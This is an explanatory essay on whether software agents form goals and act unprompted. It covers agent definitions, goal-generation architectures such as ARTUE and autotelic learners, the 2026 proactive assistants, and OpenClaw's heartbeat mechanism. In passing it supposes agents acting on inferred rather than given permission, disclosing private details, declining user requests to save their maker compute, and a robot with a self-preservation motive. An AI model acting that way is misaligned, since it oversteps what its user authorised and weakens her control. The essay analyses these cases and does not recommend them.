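# Whether software agents can form their own goals and act unprompted

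## What it means for software to act unprompted

A proactive agent is a program that can start work, make an offer or take an action without being asked, and can also choose to do nothing. Most software waits for a click or a command. Researchers have been writing about programs that take the initiative since the 1990s, and in the autumn of 2026 Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each released an assistant of this kind.

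Suppose a program has access to a woman's email and calendar. A colleague emails her to propose a meeting on Thursday at three, and the program reads the message before she does. She has not asked it to do anything. It could leave the message alone, ask her whether she wants to go, check that she is free and offer to book the meeting, or accept on her behalf and tell her afterwards. None of these is technically difficult any more, but it is hard to work out which she would want and what entitles the program to choose. Another question is where the aim of arranging the meeting came from, since she never stated it.

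### Agents, goals, triggers and harnesses

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, collected ten definitions of "agent" then in use and proposed their own. Under their definition, an agent is part of some environment, senses it and acts on it over time, follows an agenda, and acts in ways that affect what it will sense later. A payroll program does not qualify, because it runs once and then stops until somebody calls it again, and its output does not normally change its next input. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, though one that watched the typing and corrected words as they appeared might qualify. Franklin and Graesser accept that a thermostat qualifies.

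Other researchers wanted a stricter definition of an agent. *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, a 1998 survey, gives the example of a program that displays an icon when new email arrives. The survey describes this program as autonomous but does not count it as an agent, because it cannot act flexibly: it cannot pursue a goal or take the initiative when appropriate.

For most purposes, a software agent can be defined as a program that observes its surroundings over time and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. A goal is a state of affairs that the agent's choices serve to bring about. Neither definition implies that the program wants anything, since even a thermostat has a goal in this sense, such as keeping a room at twenty degrees.

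Franklin and Graesser say that an agent pursues "its own agenda", but they add that somebody else designed in the goals that software agents pursue. One of their examples, a program called Sumpy, ran in a Unix file system, where it compressed files, backed them up and went to sleep when the machine was busy. Its makers gave it the goal of compressing files, but nobody told it which file to compress on a given afternoon. Goal formation is the step at which an agent adopts a goal that no current request specifies, and Sumpy did this only in a limited sense, by picking the next file. The program with the Thursday email has to do more, because it must get from a colleague's message, and whatever it knows about the recipient, to the goal of having this meeting arranged.

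An agent also needs a trigger, which is the event, timer or periodic review that makes it consider doing something. Here, the trigger is the arrival of the email. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe a simple version from September, in which a change in a connected app starts an automation. The user says beforehand what ChatGPT should follow and what it should do with each update.

The agents now on sale run on language models, which are systems trained to continue text. A language model produces output only when something sends it input, so it cannot detect a new email by itself. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, detects the email and sends it to the model. The harness also gives the model a memory and tools, such as a calendar and a way to send replies, and limits what the model may do.

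Engineers decide that the model will see each new email, or go through the inbox every hour, but they don't decide how it will interpret a particular email or whether it will do anything in response. That some line of code always starts the agent is therefore an odd reason to conclude that it never acts unprompted.

### Autonomy and initiative

Autonomy is how far an agent proceeds without human involvement, whoever set the goal. Suppose the woman tells her agent to find a time that suits six colleagues, book a room and send round an agenda. The agent may work for hours, write thirty emails and cope with two people who change their minds, without involving her. It has a good deal of autonomy but shows no initiative, because everything it does serves her request. Now suppose the agent's only response to the Thursday email is to show her a line saying that she has a dentist's appointment at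 half past three that day. It has taken the initiative, but with little autonomy, because it goes no further without her.

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, distinguish pro-activeness from both autonomy and responsiveness. An agent in their sense is autonomous, meaning that it operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state. It can also communicate with other agents and respond in good time to changes around it. Finally, it is pro-active, meaning that it shows goal-directed behaviour "by taking the initiative".

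The meaning of "pro-active" has shifted since then, which can confuse readers of the older papers. Wooldridge and Jennings were contrasting their agents with programs that merely respond to their environment. Franklin and Graesser listed "pro-active" as another name for goal-oriented, a property that every agent has under their definition. By that standard, the agent booking a room for six people is pro-active because it works towards a goal. Compared with what the user asked for, however, the same agent is only doing as it was told. This comparison with the user's request is the useful one for deciding whether software acts unprompted. It is also closer to what worried people at the time, when Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated in 1997 whether users should hand control to such programs at all.

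Researchers still use "proactive" loosely. In *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, a proposal for a research workshop, Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) complain that their field calls reminders and recommendation lists "proactive" as readily as systems that anticipate what a person is trying to achieve. They point to organisational psychology, where proactive behaviour is self-initiated, looks to the future and aims to change something. That definition works well enough for employees, but when a harness wakes a software agent, it is unclear whether the agent's behaviour is self-initiated.

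### A definition that can settle cases

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, offer something more exact. They start from whatever specification is in force. This may be a request the user has just made, an automation rule already in place, or nothing. Relative to that specification, an action by the agent counts as proactive if all of the following hold:

- The agent itself introduces something that the specification did not already imply. It may be an opportunity to help, the moment for acting, a smaller goal along the way, a search for information, or a commitment to do something in the outside world.
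- The agent had a real alternative, such as staying silent or just finishing the job as given.
- It chose on the basis of its beliefs about the user's aims, the situation and the likely consequences.
- Its objective included a benefit that the user would endorse, or a benefit to a task they share.

Choosing how to word a requested reply or how to search for a requested fact does not count as acting unprompted. An agent also doesn't need a long memory, elaborate planning, tools or constant sensing to act unprompted. Tang and colleagues point out that a program that retrieves years of someone's history only after she asks for it is still reactive, while a warning about an immediate hazard may need no long-term memory.

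A timer is the easiest case to test. Last week the woman set a reminder for 2.45 on Thursday. It goes off while she is in the middle of something else, so the software starts the interaction. But she had already set both the time and the message, so the program had nothing to choose. Tang and colleagues also use a timer to make this point.

A spam filter is a harder case. It acts constantly without being asked, judges each message on its merits, and can leave a message alone, so it seems to have both beliefs and alternatives. But it forms no new goal of its own. Its standing job is to keep junk out of the inbox, and deciding that a particular message is junk is part of that job, however sophisticated the statistics behind it. This is true even though the mail provider probably switched the filter on and the user merely left it running. The filter therefore has plenty of autonomy but takes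 no initiative. If it noticed that the user never opens a certain newsletter and offered to unsubscribe her, it would be taking initiative, because nobody had given it the job of managing her subscriptions.

A clarifying question may or may not count as proactive. Suppose she does give an instruction this time: "Tell him yes." The agent sees the dentist's appointment and asks whether she would prefer to propose two o'clock. This question is proactive, even though it came in the middle of a task she had requested, because the agent chose to ask when it could have sent the yes, and her answer will change what it does. A program built to ask "Are you sure?" before every outgoing message is following its protocol, so its question does not count. On this definition, getting information can be as much of an intervention as booking a room, although many people would hesitate to call any question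 an act of initiative.

In the opening case, nobody has asked for anything and the agent offers to book the meeting. If it read the email, checked the calendar, judged that she would probably want to go and could have made no offer, it meets every condition. Yet mail programs have long been able to recognise a date in a message and offer to make a calendar entry from it. That feature might show her the same words, "Add this to your calendar?", but it does so for every date it recognises, including the date of a furniture sale, whether or not she would want to go.

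Speaking first is not enough, because a single offer does not reveal which sort of program made it. A few weeks of email would, since an agent that can choose to stay silent should make no offer about the furniture sale, and should perhaps stop offering to book meetings with a colleague whose invitations the user always declines. Its silences are as much evidence as its offers. Tang and colleagues exclude from their definition any alert that a program's protocol requires, even a useful one, because the program could not have stayed silent.

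The clause about benefit seems the most questionable part. An assistant that interrupts a user to sell her a premium calendar has acted unprompted in the ordinary sense, even if only the vendor gains. Tang and colleagues have a reason to exclude the sales pitch because they are defining a service, but it is relevant to anyone asking whether software acts on its own account. "Unprompted" can therefore mean only that neither a current request from the user nor a rule she set in advance determined what the agent did, whether or not the action benefited her.

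Whether an agent acted unprompted also depends on what earlier requests implied. If a user once told an agent to look after her calendar, it is unclear whether she thereby asked it to accept Thursday's meeting. Tang and colleagues allow for specifications that state an objective and leave the rest open, and an agent that fills the gap with a goal of its own choosing has taken some initiative. But obeying becomes harder to distinguish from initiating as instructions get broader, and with an instruction like "make my life easier" the distinction almost disappears. Initiative therefore comes in degrees, and a claim that a product "acts on its own" means little unless we know what its user had already told it.

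### The assistants of autumn 2026

The new assistants invite very broad instructions. Meta released the first of them, Muse, on 8 September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents it as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. According to Meta, it remembers details that a person mentioned only once and can make suggestions unprompted, such as turning a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list or proposing a menu for a dinner party. It also continues longer tasks after the person closes the app, which would be autonomy even if it never made a suggestion. Muse was at first open only to adults in the United States, as ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reported, but Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced its arrival in the European Union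 on 7 December.

On 29 September, OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on agents inside ChatGPT that each have their own computer in the cloud. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do alone. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* gives scheduling meetings as an example. At launch, dots were available to subscribers on the Pro and Business Premium plans, but not yet to Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. On 28 October, OpenAI began testing dots that text American Pro users without being texted first. In November, it added suggestions based on health data, such as another time for a workout that conflicts with a meeting. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from 2 December, announced that dots were coming to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide and that the European restriction was being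 lifted. Plus costs $20 a month, as Bonifacic (2026) noted in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*.

On 21 October, Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet, with a waiting list, to American subscribers to its Pro and Max plans (*Introducing Claude Duet*, 2026). The product is aimed at professionals and small-business owners. Each morning it sends a short brief on the most important items in the user's connected apps. It then watches those apps through the day and sends a message only when something needs attention.

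These are the sellers' own accounts, and all three companies add that their assistants check with the user before sensitive steps. Even if the accounts are accurate, they mix things that the definition separates. The timing of Duet's morning brief is set in advance, and the agent chooses only what goes in it. A message at eleven o'clock about the Thursday meeting would be different, since Duet could have sent nothing. Among OpenAI's examples for dots, watching for apartments within a budget sounds like a standing instruction from the user. Noticing that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, and checking the shop's price-match policy, sounds like initiative, because nobody asked the dot to look.

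In most of these examples, the user supplies the broad goal, such as saving money, staying fit or not missing meetings, or would at least recognise it at once as their own. The agent chooses the smaller goal and when to act on it. This is a modest kind of goal formation, but it is still far from what a chatbot does, which is to answer and then wait. According to the ABC News report, an agent could in theory go as far as receiving a coworker's message, working out what its user might want to say and sending the reply by itself.

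### The working parts

Tang and colleagues describe the core of a proactive agent as a loop in which the agent builds a picture of the situation, decides whether to intervene, assembles an action and adjusts to the reaction. The agent also needs some other parts around that loop, and the Thursday email passes through all of them.

Unprompted action begins with a source of goals, which turns "he proposes a meeting" into "get this meeting arranged". The source may be a mechanism programmers built for the purpose or something in the language model itself. To judge whether the user would want to go, the agent relies on a user model, its stored or inferred picture of her habits, preferences, aims and current state. It then makes an intervention decision, choosing whether to stay silent, ask, suggest or act. The user accepts, refuses, ignores the offer or switches the agent off, and her reaction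 may affect what it does next time.

An agent's intervention depth is how far it goes without being asked. It may draft a reply and keep it ready, show the user the draft, or send it. Sending should depend on authorisation, meaning permission the user has actually given, not permission the agent infers from her accepting similar meetings before. Everything else the agent does draws on what it observes and remembers, and it has to read a lot because a program can hardly pick out the one email that matters without reading the others. It may then disclose some of what it has read. For example, a reply that declines a three o'clock meeting because of a dentist appointment reveals the appointment to a colleague.

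## How programs are built to generate goals

Programmers have used several methods to get a program from a colleague's email to the goal of arranging a meeting. The methods differ mainly in how much the programmers fix in advance. In the simplest programs, the programmers write the goal or the user types it in, and the program only works out how to reach it. In the least constrained programs, the program makes up goals to practise on, and the programmers supply little more than a range of possible goals and a measure of which are worth trying.

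### Given goals, subgoals and intentions

A satnav gets its goal from the driver, who enters a destination, and everything the program does afterwards serves that goal. A planner is also given its goal. It is a program that takes a description of the present situation, a goal and a list of available actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the situation to the goal.

Planners do produce minor goals. If the goal is a meeting of six people in a booked room, the program first needs a time when all six are free, so finding that time becomes a subgoal. Programmers often write the instructions for breaking tasks down this way. Programs can also learn subgoals through reinforcement learning, improving by trial and error in response to a numerical reward. According to *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), such a program can identify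 useful intermediate states by grouping and comparing records of its earlier attempts. In hierarchical versions, one part of the program sets a series of targets for another part and earns reward when the whole task goes well. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) note in their survey, *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, that most of these systems choose their targets from a hand-defined space, such as the positions in a maze.

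A subgoal lasts only as long as the goal it serves. If the user cancels the six-person meeting, the program no longer needs to find a time for it. Someone still has to supply the main goal, the available actions, and usually the set of possible subgoals.

In the belief-desire-intention design, a program can form a goal in response to an event as well as a request. The design comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of practical reasoning, which centres on intentions. Pezzulo, Calvi and Castelfranchi call it the most famous agent design of this type and credit it to Rao and Georgeff in 1995. Its psychological terms refer to fairly ordinary data structures. Beliefs are the program's stored information about the world. Desires are states of affairs that the program is set up to favour, and they may conflict with one another. Intentions are the desired states it has committed to bringing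 about, together with its plans for doing so.

An agent of this design could respond to the Thursday email by adding a belief that a colleague has proposed a meeting at three. It already has a belief that the user sees her dentist at half past three. It then searches a library of plans, each with a triggering event and a condition. One plan applies when a colleague proposes a meeting and the hour is free, and its goal is to add the meeting to the calendar. Another applies when the hour is taken, and its goal is to agree on a different time. The second plan matches, so the agent adopts that goal and starts the first step, which might be to look for a free hour on Friday.

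Once the agent has formed an intention, it does not reconsider it from scratch with every new email. The intention also rules out other options, so the agent should not offer the same free hour on Friday to somebody else while it waits for an answer. This persistence can be a nuisance when circumstances change. If the colleague writes that he has solved the problem without a meeting, the agent should stop trying to arrange one. Designers therefore have to decide how often the agent checks whether an intention still makes sense.

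This counts as goal formation because nobody asked the agent to agree on a different time, but a programmer foresaw the situation and wrote the goal for it. In the basic design, the programmer supplies the desires, the plans and the conditions for using each plan, so an email that matches none of them produces no goal.

### Standing motives

Writing a plan for every situation is laborious, and it doesn't explain where goals originally come from. An agent may get its goals from another agent, which may have got them from a third, but the chain has to start somewhere. *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) proposes that it starts with agents that have motivations.

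Luck and d'Inverno's scheme has three tiers, defined in Z, a mathematical language for specifying software. An object is anything with a set of attributes and a set of possible actions. An agent is an object with at least one goal, and an autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation. The second tier is so broad that it can include a coffee cup. A cup on a table is an object, but when somebody fills it with coffee, it becomes her agent for storing coffee because it now serves her goal. Luck and d'Inverno claim only that the cup satisfies a goal, not that it possesses one. When it no longer serves anyone's purpose, it goes back to being an object.

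A motivation is a desire or preference that can lead an agent to generate goals. Unlike a goal, it does not describe a state of the world. Luck and d'Inverno give the example of greed, which specifies nothing in particular to achieve but may lead to the goal of robbing a bank. They also imagine a factory robot with motivations of achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It normally generates goals of attaching tyres to cars. When its power runs low, it may replace its current goal with recharging its batteries, and when it is about to overheat, it can generate the goal of pausing for a while without being ordered to.

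Luck and d'Inverno use "autonomous" differently from the previous section. By their definition, an agent that spends a week alone carrying out one instruction is not autonomous. They also treat autonomy as all or nothing, since an agent either has motivations or lacks them.

In the robot example, motives and goals seem less distinct than the definitions suggest. Luck and d'Inverno define the robot's achievement motive in terms of fixing tyres onto cars and its hunger in terms of maintaining power levels. A full battery is a describable state of the world, so "hunger" could equally be called a standing goal. The design does make the robot's behaviour less directly dependent on what the programmer writes, because the programmer supplies the motives and some way of turning them into goals, and the robot settles which goal to have at a given time. Whether that goal is the robot's own is a separate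 and harder question.

An agent's motives also affect how it responds when others want something from it. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, separates executive autonomy (how an agent carries out its goals) from motivational autonomy (the goals themselves). To keep control over its goals, an agent must adopt another agent's goal only when doing so serves a goal it already has, a condition he calls "self-interested goal adoption". Others can influence the agent only indirectly, through its beliefs, and they cannot change those beliefs with promises or threats. For example, a woman who is offered a bonus to work on Saturday may agree because she wants the money, but the bonus cannot make her believe that it is a different day.

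People may not want an assistant to meet a demanding form of this condition. If the assistant's only prior goal is to help its user, every request she makes serves that goal, so the condition excludes none of them. If the assistant also has a goal of saving its maker money on computing, it might decline to compare forty flights for her. This kind of independence suits an agent that negotiates with strangers' agents, where adopting whatever goal the other side proposes would be disastrous. In either case, the programmer still supplies the first goals, and the agent judges all later ones against them.

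### Goals from surprises

Luck and d'Inverno did not specify exactly how an agent gets from a motivation to a goal. In *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010) offered a procedure for one common case, in which an agent forms a new goal because something unexpected happens. They called the general model goal-driven autonomy and built a program, ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), to test it.

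In this model the planner produces a list of expectations along with each plan. If the plan is to carry cargo to a port, the expectations describe what the agent should observe after each action, such as where the ship will be. Four steps then follow, which Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011), in *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge*, set out along with ARTUE's way of doing each:

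1. The agent looks for a discrepancy between what it expected and what it observes. ARTUE compares the two sets of facts and picks out the differences. Suppose that it finds signs of bad weather that the plan did not predict.
2. It generates an explanation, which is a hypothesis about the cause. ARTUE does this with a system that keeps track of which conclusions rest on which assumptions. Here the explanation might be that a storm is approaching.
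3. It formulates a goal in response to the explanation. ARTUE has rules for this, and one of them could link an approaching storm to the goal of getting the ship to shelter.
4. It manages the goals it now has. Delivering the cargo and sheltering from the storm are both pending, and ARTUE ranks goals by a fixed level of importance attached to each. The planner receives the goal of sheltering, and the cargo waits.

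The same steps would let an office assistant react when an expected event doesn't happen. If a plumber promised to confirm a visit by noon and no message has arrived by one, that is a discrepancy. The assistant might explain it by supposing that the plumber forgot, form the goal of finding out whether he is coming, and rank that goal below a more urgent one.

Many discrepancies need no response. In *Toward Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation*, Kondrakunta and Gogineni call any mismatch between expectation and observation an anomaly, and reserve the word "problem" for an anomaly that the agent needs to address. For example, an assistant should not form a goal every time an email arrives four minutes later than usual. When an agent does find a problem, it must still decide whether to form a new goal or change an old one into something similar but achievable. Kondrakunta, Gogineni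 and Cox (2022) propose a procedure for making this choice, and describe how to balance the two options as an important open problem.

Molineaux and his colleagues tested ARTUE on three scenarios in the TAO Sandbox, a simulator in which US Navy officers train for anti-submarine warfare. In one, the agent's ship is identifying nearby vessels when a hidden submarine attacks, which gives the agent reason to find and destroy the submarine. In another, the ship is carrying cargo when lightning strikes an iceberg and a severe storm arises, so it has to seek shelter and rescue people from a sinking ship. In the third, the ship is hunting a submarine and has to sweep the mines that the submarine lays. The researchers found that ARTUE performed well and that each of its components contributed to the result.

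*Goal-Driven Autonomy for Responding to Unexpected Events in Strategy Simulations* (Klenk, Molineaux and Aha, 2012) compared ARTUE in two simulations with a program that planned once at the start and another that made a new plan whenever a discrepancy appeared. ARTUE outperformed both in scenarios that involved unobserved objects or offered opportunities outside the current mission. The replanning program is the more informative comparison because it also notices surprises, but it keeps its original goal. If that goal is to deliver cargo, it will treat a sinking ship as at most an obstacle to avoid. These scenarios reward agents that can change their goals, so the results are good evidence that ARTUE can do this but weaker evidence about how often an agent would need to.

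### Who writes the rules

ARTUE's goals came from principles that human experts wrote for the simulation. Each principle described a situation, the goal to form in it and how important that goal was. ARTUE therefore could not form a goal for a situation the experts had not foreseen. The belief-desire-intention agent, with its library of plans, has the same weakness.

Powell and his colleagues tried to reduce this work with a version called T-ARTUE, which learned the principles by asking an expert. When it met a discrepancy unlike any in its memory, it could ask which goal to pursue. After several similar cases it could propose a general rule, such as seeking shelter when there are signs of a storm, and the expert would confirm or reject it. The expert could also review and correct its decisions after a trial. The researchers trained T-ARTUE in two of the scenarios for thirty trials each and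 repeated this ten times. It maintained 90 per cent of optimal performance after five trials of the submarine hunt and after fifteen of the iceberg scenario. It needed an average of 26.9 queries to learn the submarine hunt and 11.2 to learn the iceberg scenario.

The expert in these tests was a program, so the tests did not measure how patiently a naval officer would tolerate the questions. When Powell and colleagues made the expert miss some of the mistakes, T-ARTUE took longer to learn but ended up performing almost as well. Without any criticism, it could fail catastrophically because of a wrong assumption it made early and could not correct through its queries. The programmers did not have to write the rules in advance, but the judgement about which goals are appropriate still came from outside T-ARTUE.

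Another version, M-ARTUE, replaced the rules with motives. It had three of them: a social motive to pursue goals that its operators provided, an opportunity motive to conserve resources and keep options open, and an exploration motive to visit new states. For each motive *m*, the program calculated an urgency *u* in the current situation, and a fitness *f* that measured how well the plan for a possible goal *g* would satisfy the motive. It then chose the goal with the highest total:

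score(*g*) = sum over all motives *m* of *u*(*m*) × *f*(*m*, *g*)

An example with invented numbers shows how this changes an agent's goal without any instruction. Suppose a rover is low on power, so the urgency is 0.9 for opportunity, 0.2 for exploration and 0.3 for the social motive. Recharging has fitnesses of 0.8, 0.1 and 0 for those motives, in that order, so it scores 0.74. Driving to a place that an operator chose has fitnesses of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, so it scores 0.54, and the rover recharges. M-ARTUE's social urgency grows the longer the agent goes without achieving any operator's goal. If it reaches 0.7 and nothing else changes, driving to the operator's destination scores 0.94 and the rover sets off.

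M-ARTUE performed about as well as ARTUE on a simulated Mars mission with up to three rovers, and its programmers didn't have to write rules for choosing goals on Mars. They instead supplied the three motives, the formulas for urgency and fitness, and the world model the planner used to predict each plan's outcome.

### Whether a program needs explicit goals at all

McKenney and Ruml (2023) argue in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA* that this machinery for goals is unnecessary, because a good planner with one permanent aim, to keep costs low, will behave as though it were forming and switching goals.

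In one small naval game, an agent controls a warship that protects cargo ships from submarines it can detect only from an adjacent square. The programmers assigned a penalty to each event: 1 for a move, 10 for damage to the warship, 40 for its loss, 20 for damage to a cargo ship and 80 for its loss. Before each move, the agent generates thirty possible versions of the world that fit what it has observed so far, with submarines in different places. For each available move, it plans five steps ahead in every imagined world and averages the penalties. It then makes the move with the lowest average. This technique is called hindsight optimisation.

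In 200 randomly generated worlds, the agent had lower average costs than ships that stayed still, moved at random, patrolled a fixed rectangle or rushed to protect a cargo ship after an attack. Only an agent that could see the submarines did better. The planning agent also began to patrol, although patrolling was not written into its program. In one case it estimated that there were no submarines and stayed where it was to save the cost of moving, then changed its behaviour when two cargo ships were attacked at once.

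McKenney and Ruml did not run ARTUE in this game. Their fixed and reactive patrols resemble the simpler programs that ARTUE had beaten earlier, so the experiment shows that a planner can handle this kind of task, but not which approach is better. They do have a good reply to the finding that ARTUE got worse without its goal-reasoning component, which is that removing the carburettor from a petrol engine also makes it worse but does not prove that every engine needs one.

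In the planning agent, the programmer assigns penalties to outcomes instead of listing goals. Losing a cargo ship counts as twice as bad as losing a warship, so the agent will sacrifice itself to save a cargo ship. The programmer also supplied the agent's model of how submarines behave, which in this case was slightly wrong. The agent does have the goal of guarding the cargo route, because its choices serve to keep the route safe, even though that goal isn't written anywhere in its memory. This makes its goals harder to inspect than ARTUE's. A person can read ARTUE's list of pending goals, but would have to infer the planner's from its table of penalties and the many hypothetical submarines it considers.

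### Goals for practice

Unlike the agents described so far, some programs have no job yet and are meant to learn skills that may be useful later. Research on these programs has roots in the study of how children learn. Colas and his colleagues call an agent autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "end", if it is motivated to represent, generate, pursue and master its own goals.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the programmer defines the reward, such as points in a video game. An autotelic agent sets its own goals and generates its own rewards by checking whether it has achieved them. Colas and colleagues therefore define a goal as a compact description of what the agent is trying to achieve, together with a function that measures how far it has succeeded. For a robot arm moving a block, the description might be the block's target coordinates, and the function might give a reward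 of 1 when the block is close enough to them and 0 otherwise.

The agent observes its surroundings, selects a goal, tries to reach it and stores what happened. It then updates its behaviour and sometimes how it chooses goals. It can also learn from failed attempts. For example, if an agent controlling an arm tries to push a block to the left but pushes it to the right, it can treat the stored attempt as a success at reaching the right-hand position and learn from that.

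What the agent learns depends heavily on which goals it selects. It could prefer unusual goals, or goals of medium difficulty. A widely used alternative is learning progress, which in its simplest form is the change in the success rate on a goal:

learning progress = |recent success rate − earlier success rate|

Suppose that a robot arm has three goals available, and that it has tried each of them many times in two successive periods.

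| Goal | Earlier success rate | Recent success rate | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch a cup | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Stack two blocks | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Lift the workbench | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent chooses to practise stacking blocks because it can already touch the cup, and practice has not yet improved its attempts on the workbench. If its stacking score later reaches 0.95 and stays there, its progress falls to zero and it moves on to something else, without a programmer having to schedule the change.

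The formula uses the absolute value so that a drop in success also counts as learning progress. If the agent's success at touching the cup fell from 0.95 to 0.70, learning progress on that goal would be 0.25 as well, and the agent would go back to practising it. Some systems also multiply progress by the failure rate to favour goals the agent has not yet mastered. For the blocks, this gives 0.45 × 0.25, or about 0.11.

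Learning progress has an advantage over medium difficulty when chance is involved. Suppose the arm could also flip a coin and try to get heads. Its success rate would stay near 0.5, the ideal level under a medium-difficulty rule, even though there is nothing to learn. Learning progress would be close to zero once the agent had flipped the coin often enough for its estimates to settle.

A score of zero is ambiguous, though. The arm may never be able to lift the workbench, or it may succeed after learning to use a lever. Agents therefore usually favour goals with high progress but still try the others occasionally. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) examines a related measure, the progress a learner makes in finding shorter descriptions of its data, and proves that the probability of a further improvement shrinks exponentially with the time since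 the last one. This gives some support to losing interest in a goal after a long stagnation, at least where the proof's assumptions hold. According to the paper, how to generate goals or data that keep learning going indefinitely is an open problem.

### What an autotelic agent starts with

An agent that "sets its own goals" may only be choosing among goals its programmer defined. Colas and colleagues identify four things that an autotelic agent might learn: how to represent goals, which goals are possible, which to select, and how to tell whether it has achieved one. They count an agent as autotelic if it selects its own goals, and in simple agents of this kind the programmer provides the other three. For many of the existing systems in their table, people defined both the representation of goals and the reward function beforehand. Systems that learned more for themselves tended to do so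 within a narrow domain, such as images of a scene or positions on a plane.

The classification also depends on what counts as part of the agent. Agent57, a program that plays video games, begins each round by selecting how much weight to give to exploring and how much to the game's own rewards. Its makers did not describe this as choosing a goal. Colas and his colleagues point out that the same program is autotelic if the selecting mechanism counts as part of the agent, but not if it counts as part of the surrounding apparatus. A similar ambiguity affects today's assistants, since a harness and a language model may together generate a goal that neither would have generated alone.

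Some programs generate goals they have not encountered before. One called IMAGINE learned goals as sentences, from descriptions that a simulated social partner gave it. It detected patterns in these sentences and recombined their parts, so an agent that had encountered "grow the red plant" and "grasp the blue door" might generate "grasp the red plant". Colas and his colleagues treat this as a first step towards creative goals. People still supplied the language, and the recombining mechanism was simple.

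Even a program that invented its own goals would need a way to tell good ones from bad. According to *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an engineered signal or generator still defines what counts as progress throughout this research, whether it measures novelty, prediction error, learning progress or something else. Of everything the programmer contributes, this is the hardest to remove. An agent built to seek learning progress may choose a goal that surprises its makers, but it cannot reject learning progress as the basis for its choice.

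Learning progress would be a poor basis for choosing an office assistant's goals, because it is a measure of what helps the agent learn, regardless of what the user wants. An assistant that chose goals this way might decline more invitations because its success rate at declining them was rising quickly. The measure makes more sense in a simulation, where an agent can fail thousands of times without bothering anyone before it starts working for a person.

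### Language models as a source of goals

With a language model, any sentence that describes a state of affairs can serve as a goal. This removes much of the work of defining a goal space, but it makes choosing a goal harder. An agent can estimate its progress on three goals by trying each fifty times, but it cannot do that for every task that can be put into words.

*MAGELLAN* (2025) presents a way for an agent to predict its learning progress across a large number of goals. Earlier methods either coped badly with so many goals or needed experts to sort them into categories, so that the agent could measure its progress on each category. MAGELLAN uses the agent's own language model to predict progress from the relations between goals. If the agent gets better at picking up a red cup, for example, its predicted progress on picking up a blue one should rise, even if it has never tried. The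 agent used these predictions to order its practice, which let it master every goal in a large set. It still chose only from goals already in that set, and people had decided that it should choose them by learning progress.

Nachkov and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, gave a language model more freedom. Their agent receives prompts and feedback from a user, but it proposes its own tasks and keeps a long-term memory in files. There is no formula for interest, and the model writes down what to do next. The programmers made writing a task a fixed stage in the agent's loop, so the agent could not choose to have no goal. Nachkov and colleagues accept that the implementation or the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before anything else) always constrains such goals, even if the prompt is as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment".

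A prompt like that leaves nearly everything to the model's training, including what counts as interesting. The programmer no longer writes a measure of interest, but has picked a model that already has tendencies, which may differ from a person's. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that language models and people choose different goals when they direct their own learning.

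## Whether language-model agents have goals of their own

Nachkov and colleagues' agent had to set itself a task, but an assistant that only monitors an inbox does not. The text that activates the assistant may contain a specific request or almost no instructions. If the assistant then pursues a goal that nobody mentioned, the goal may seem to be its own.

### What wakes an agent

OpenClaw is an open-source program for running agents, and its documentation gives the exact text that starts the model. According to OpenClaw's automation guide, an agent can start at a scheduled time, when another program contacts it over the web, or when an email arrives from an approved sender. The Thursday email could therefore start the agent directly if the colleague was an approved sender.

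Users can also give the agent permanent instructions, called standing orders. OpenClaw's *Standing orders* recommends that each one state what the agent may do, when it should act, what needs approval and when it should stop and ask. One example begins "You own the weekly report" and tells the agent to compile and send the report every Friday. A standing order doesn't start the agent by itself, so users pair it with a schedule or an event. OpenClaw advises users not to begin with an instruction as broad as "do whatever you think is best".

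The heartbeat is a regular check for anything that needs attention, even if nothing in particular has happened. In the version that OpenClaw documents most fully, it works like this:

1. A timer in the harness comes due, by default every thirty minutes. The harness skips the check if it falls outside the hours the user has allowed or if the agent is busy.
2. The harness looks for a file called HEARTBEAT.md, where the user can keep a short checklist, such as scanning the inbox for anything urgent. If the file exists but is empty, the harness does not call the model at all.
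3. Otherwise, the harness sends the model a fixed message in the same form as a message from the user. The message tells the model to read the checklist and follow it strictly, to leave old tasks from earlier chats alone, and to reply with a set code if nothing needs attention.
4. If the model replies with the code, the harness discards the reply and the user sees nothing. Any other reply is an alert, which the harness delivers if the user has chosen somewhere for alerts to go.

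Later versions of OpenClaw turn the heartbeat into an ordinary scheduled job. According to *Heartbeat migration*, setup now creates a job called "Proactive check", which also runs every thirty minutes by default, and the agent can update the job's notes while it runs.

When there is a checklist, the agent is mostly carrying out the user's standing instructions on a timer. If the file is missing, the harness still sends the message and, according to the documentation, "the model decides what to do". The message refers to the missing checklist and rules out old tasks, so it gives the model hardly any goal.

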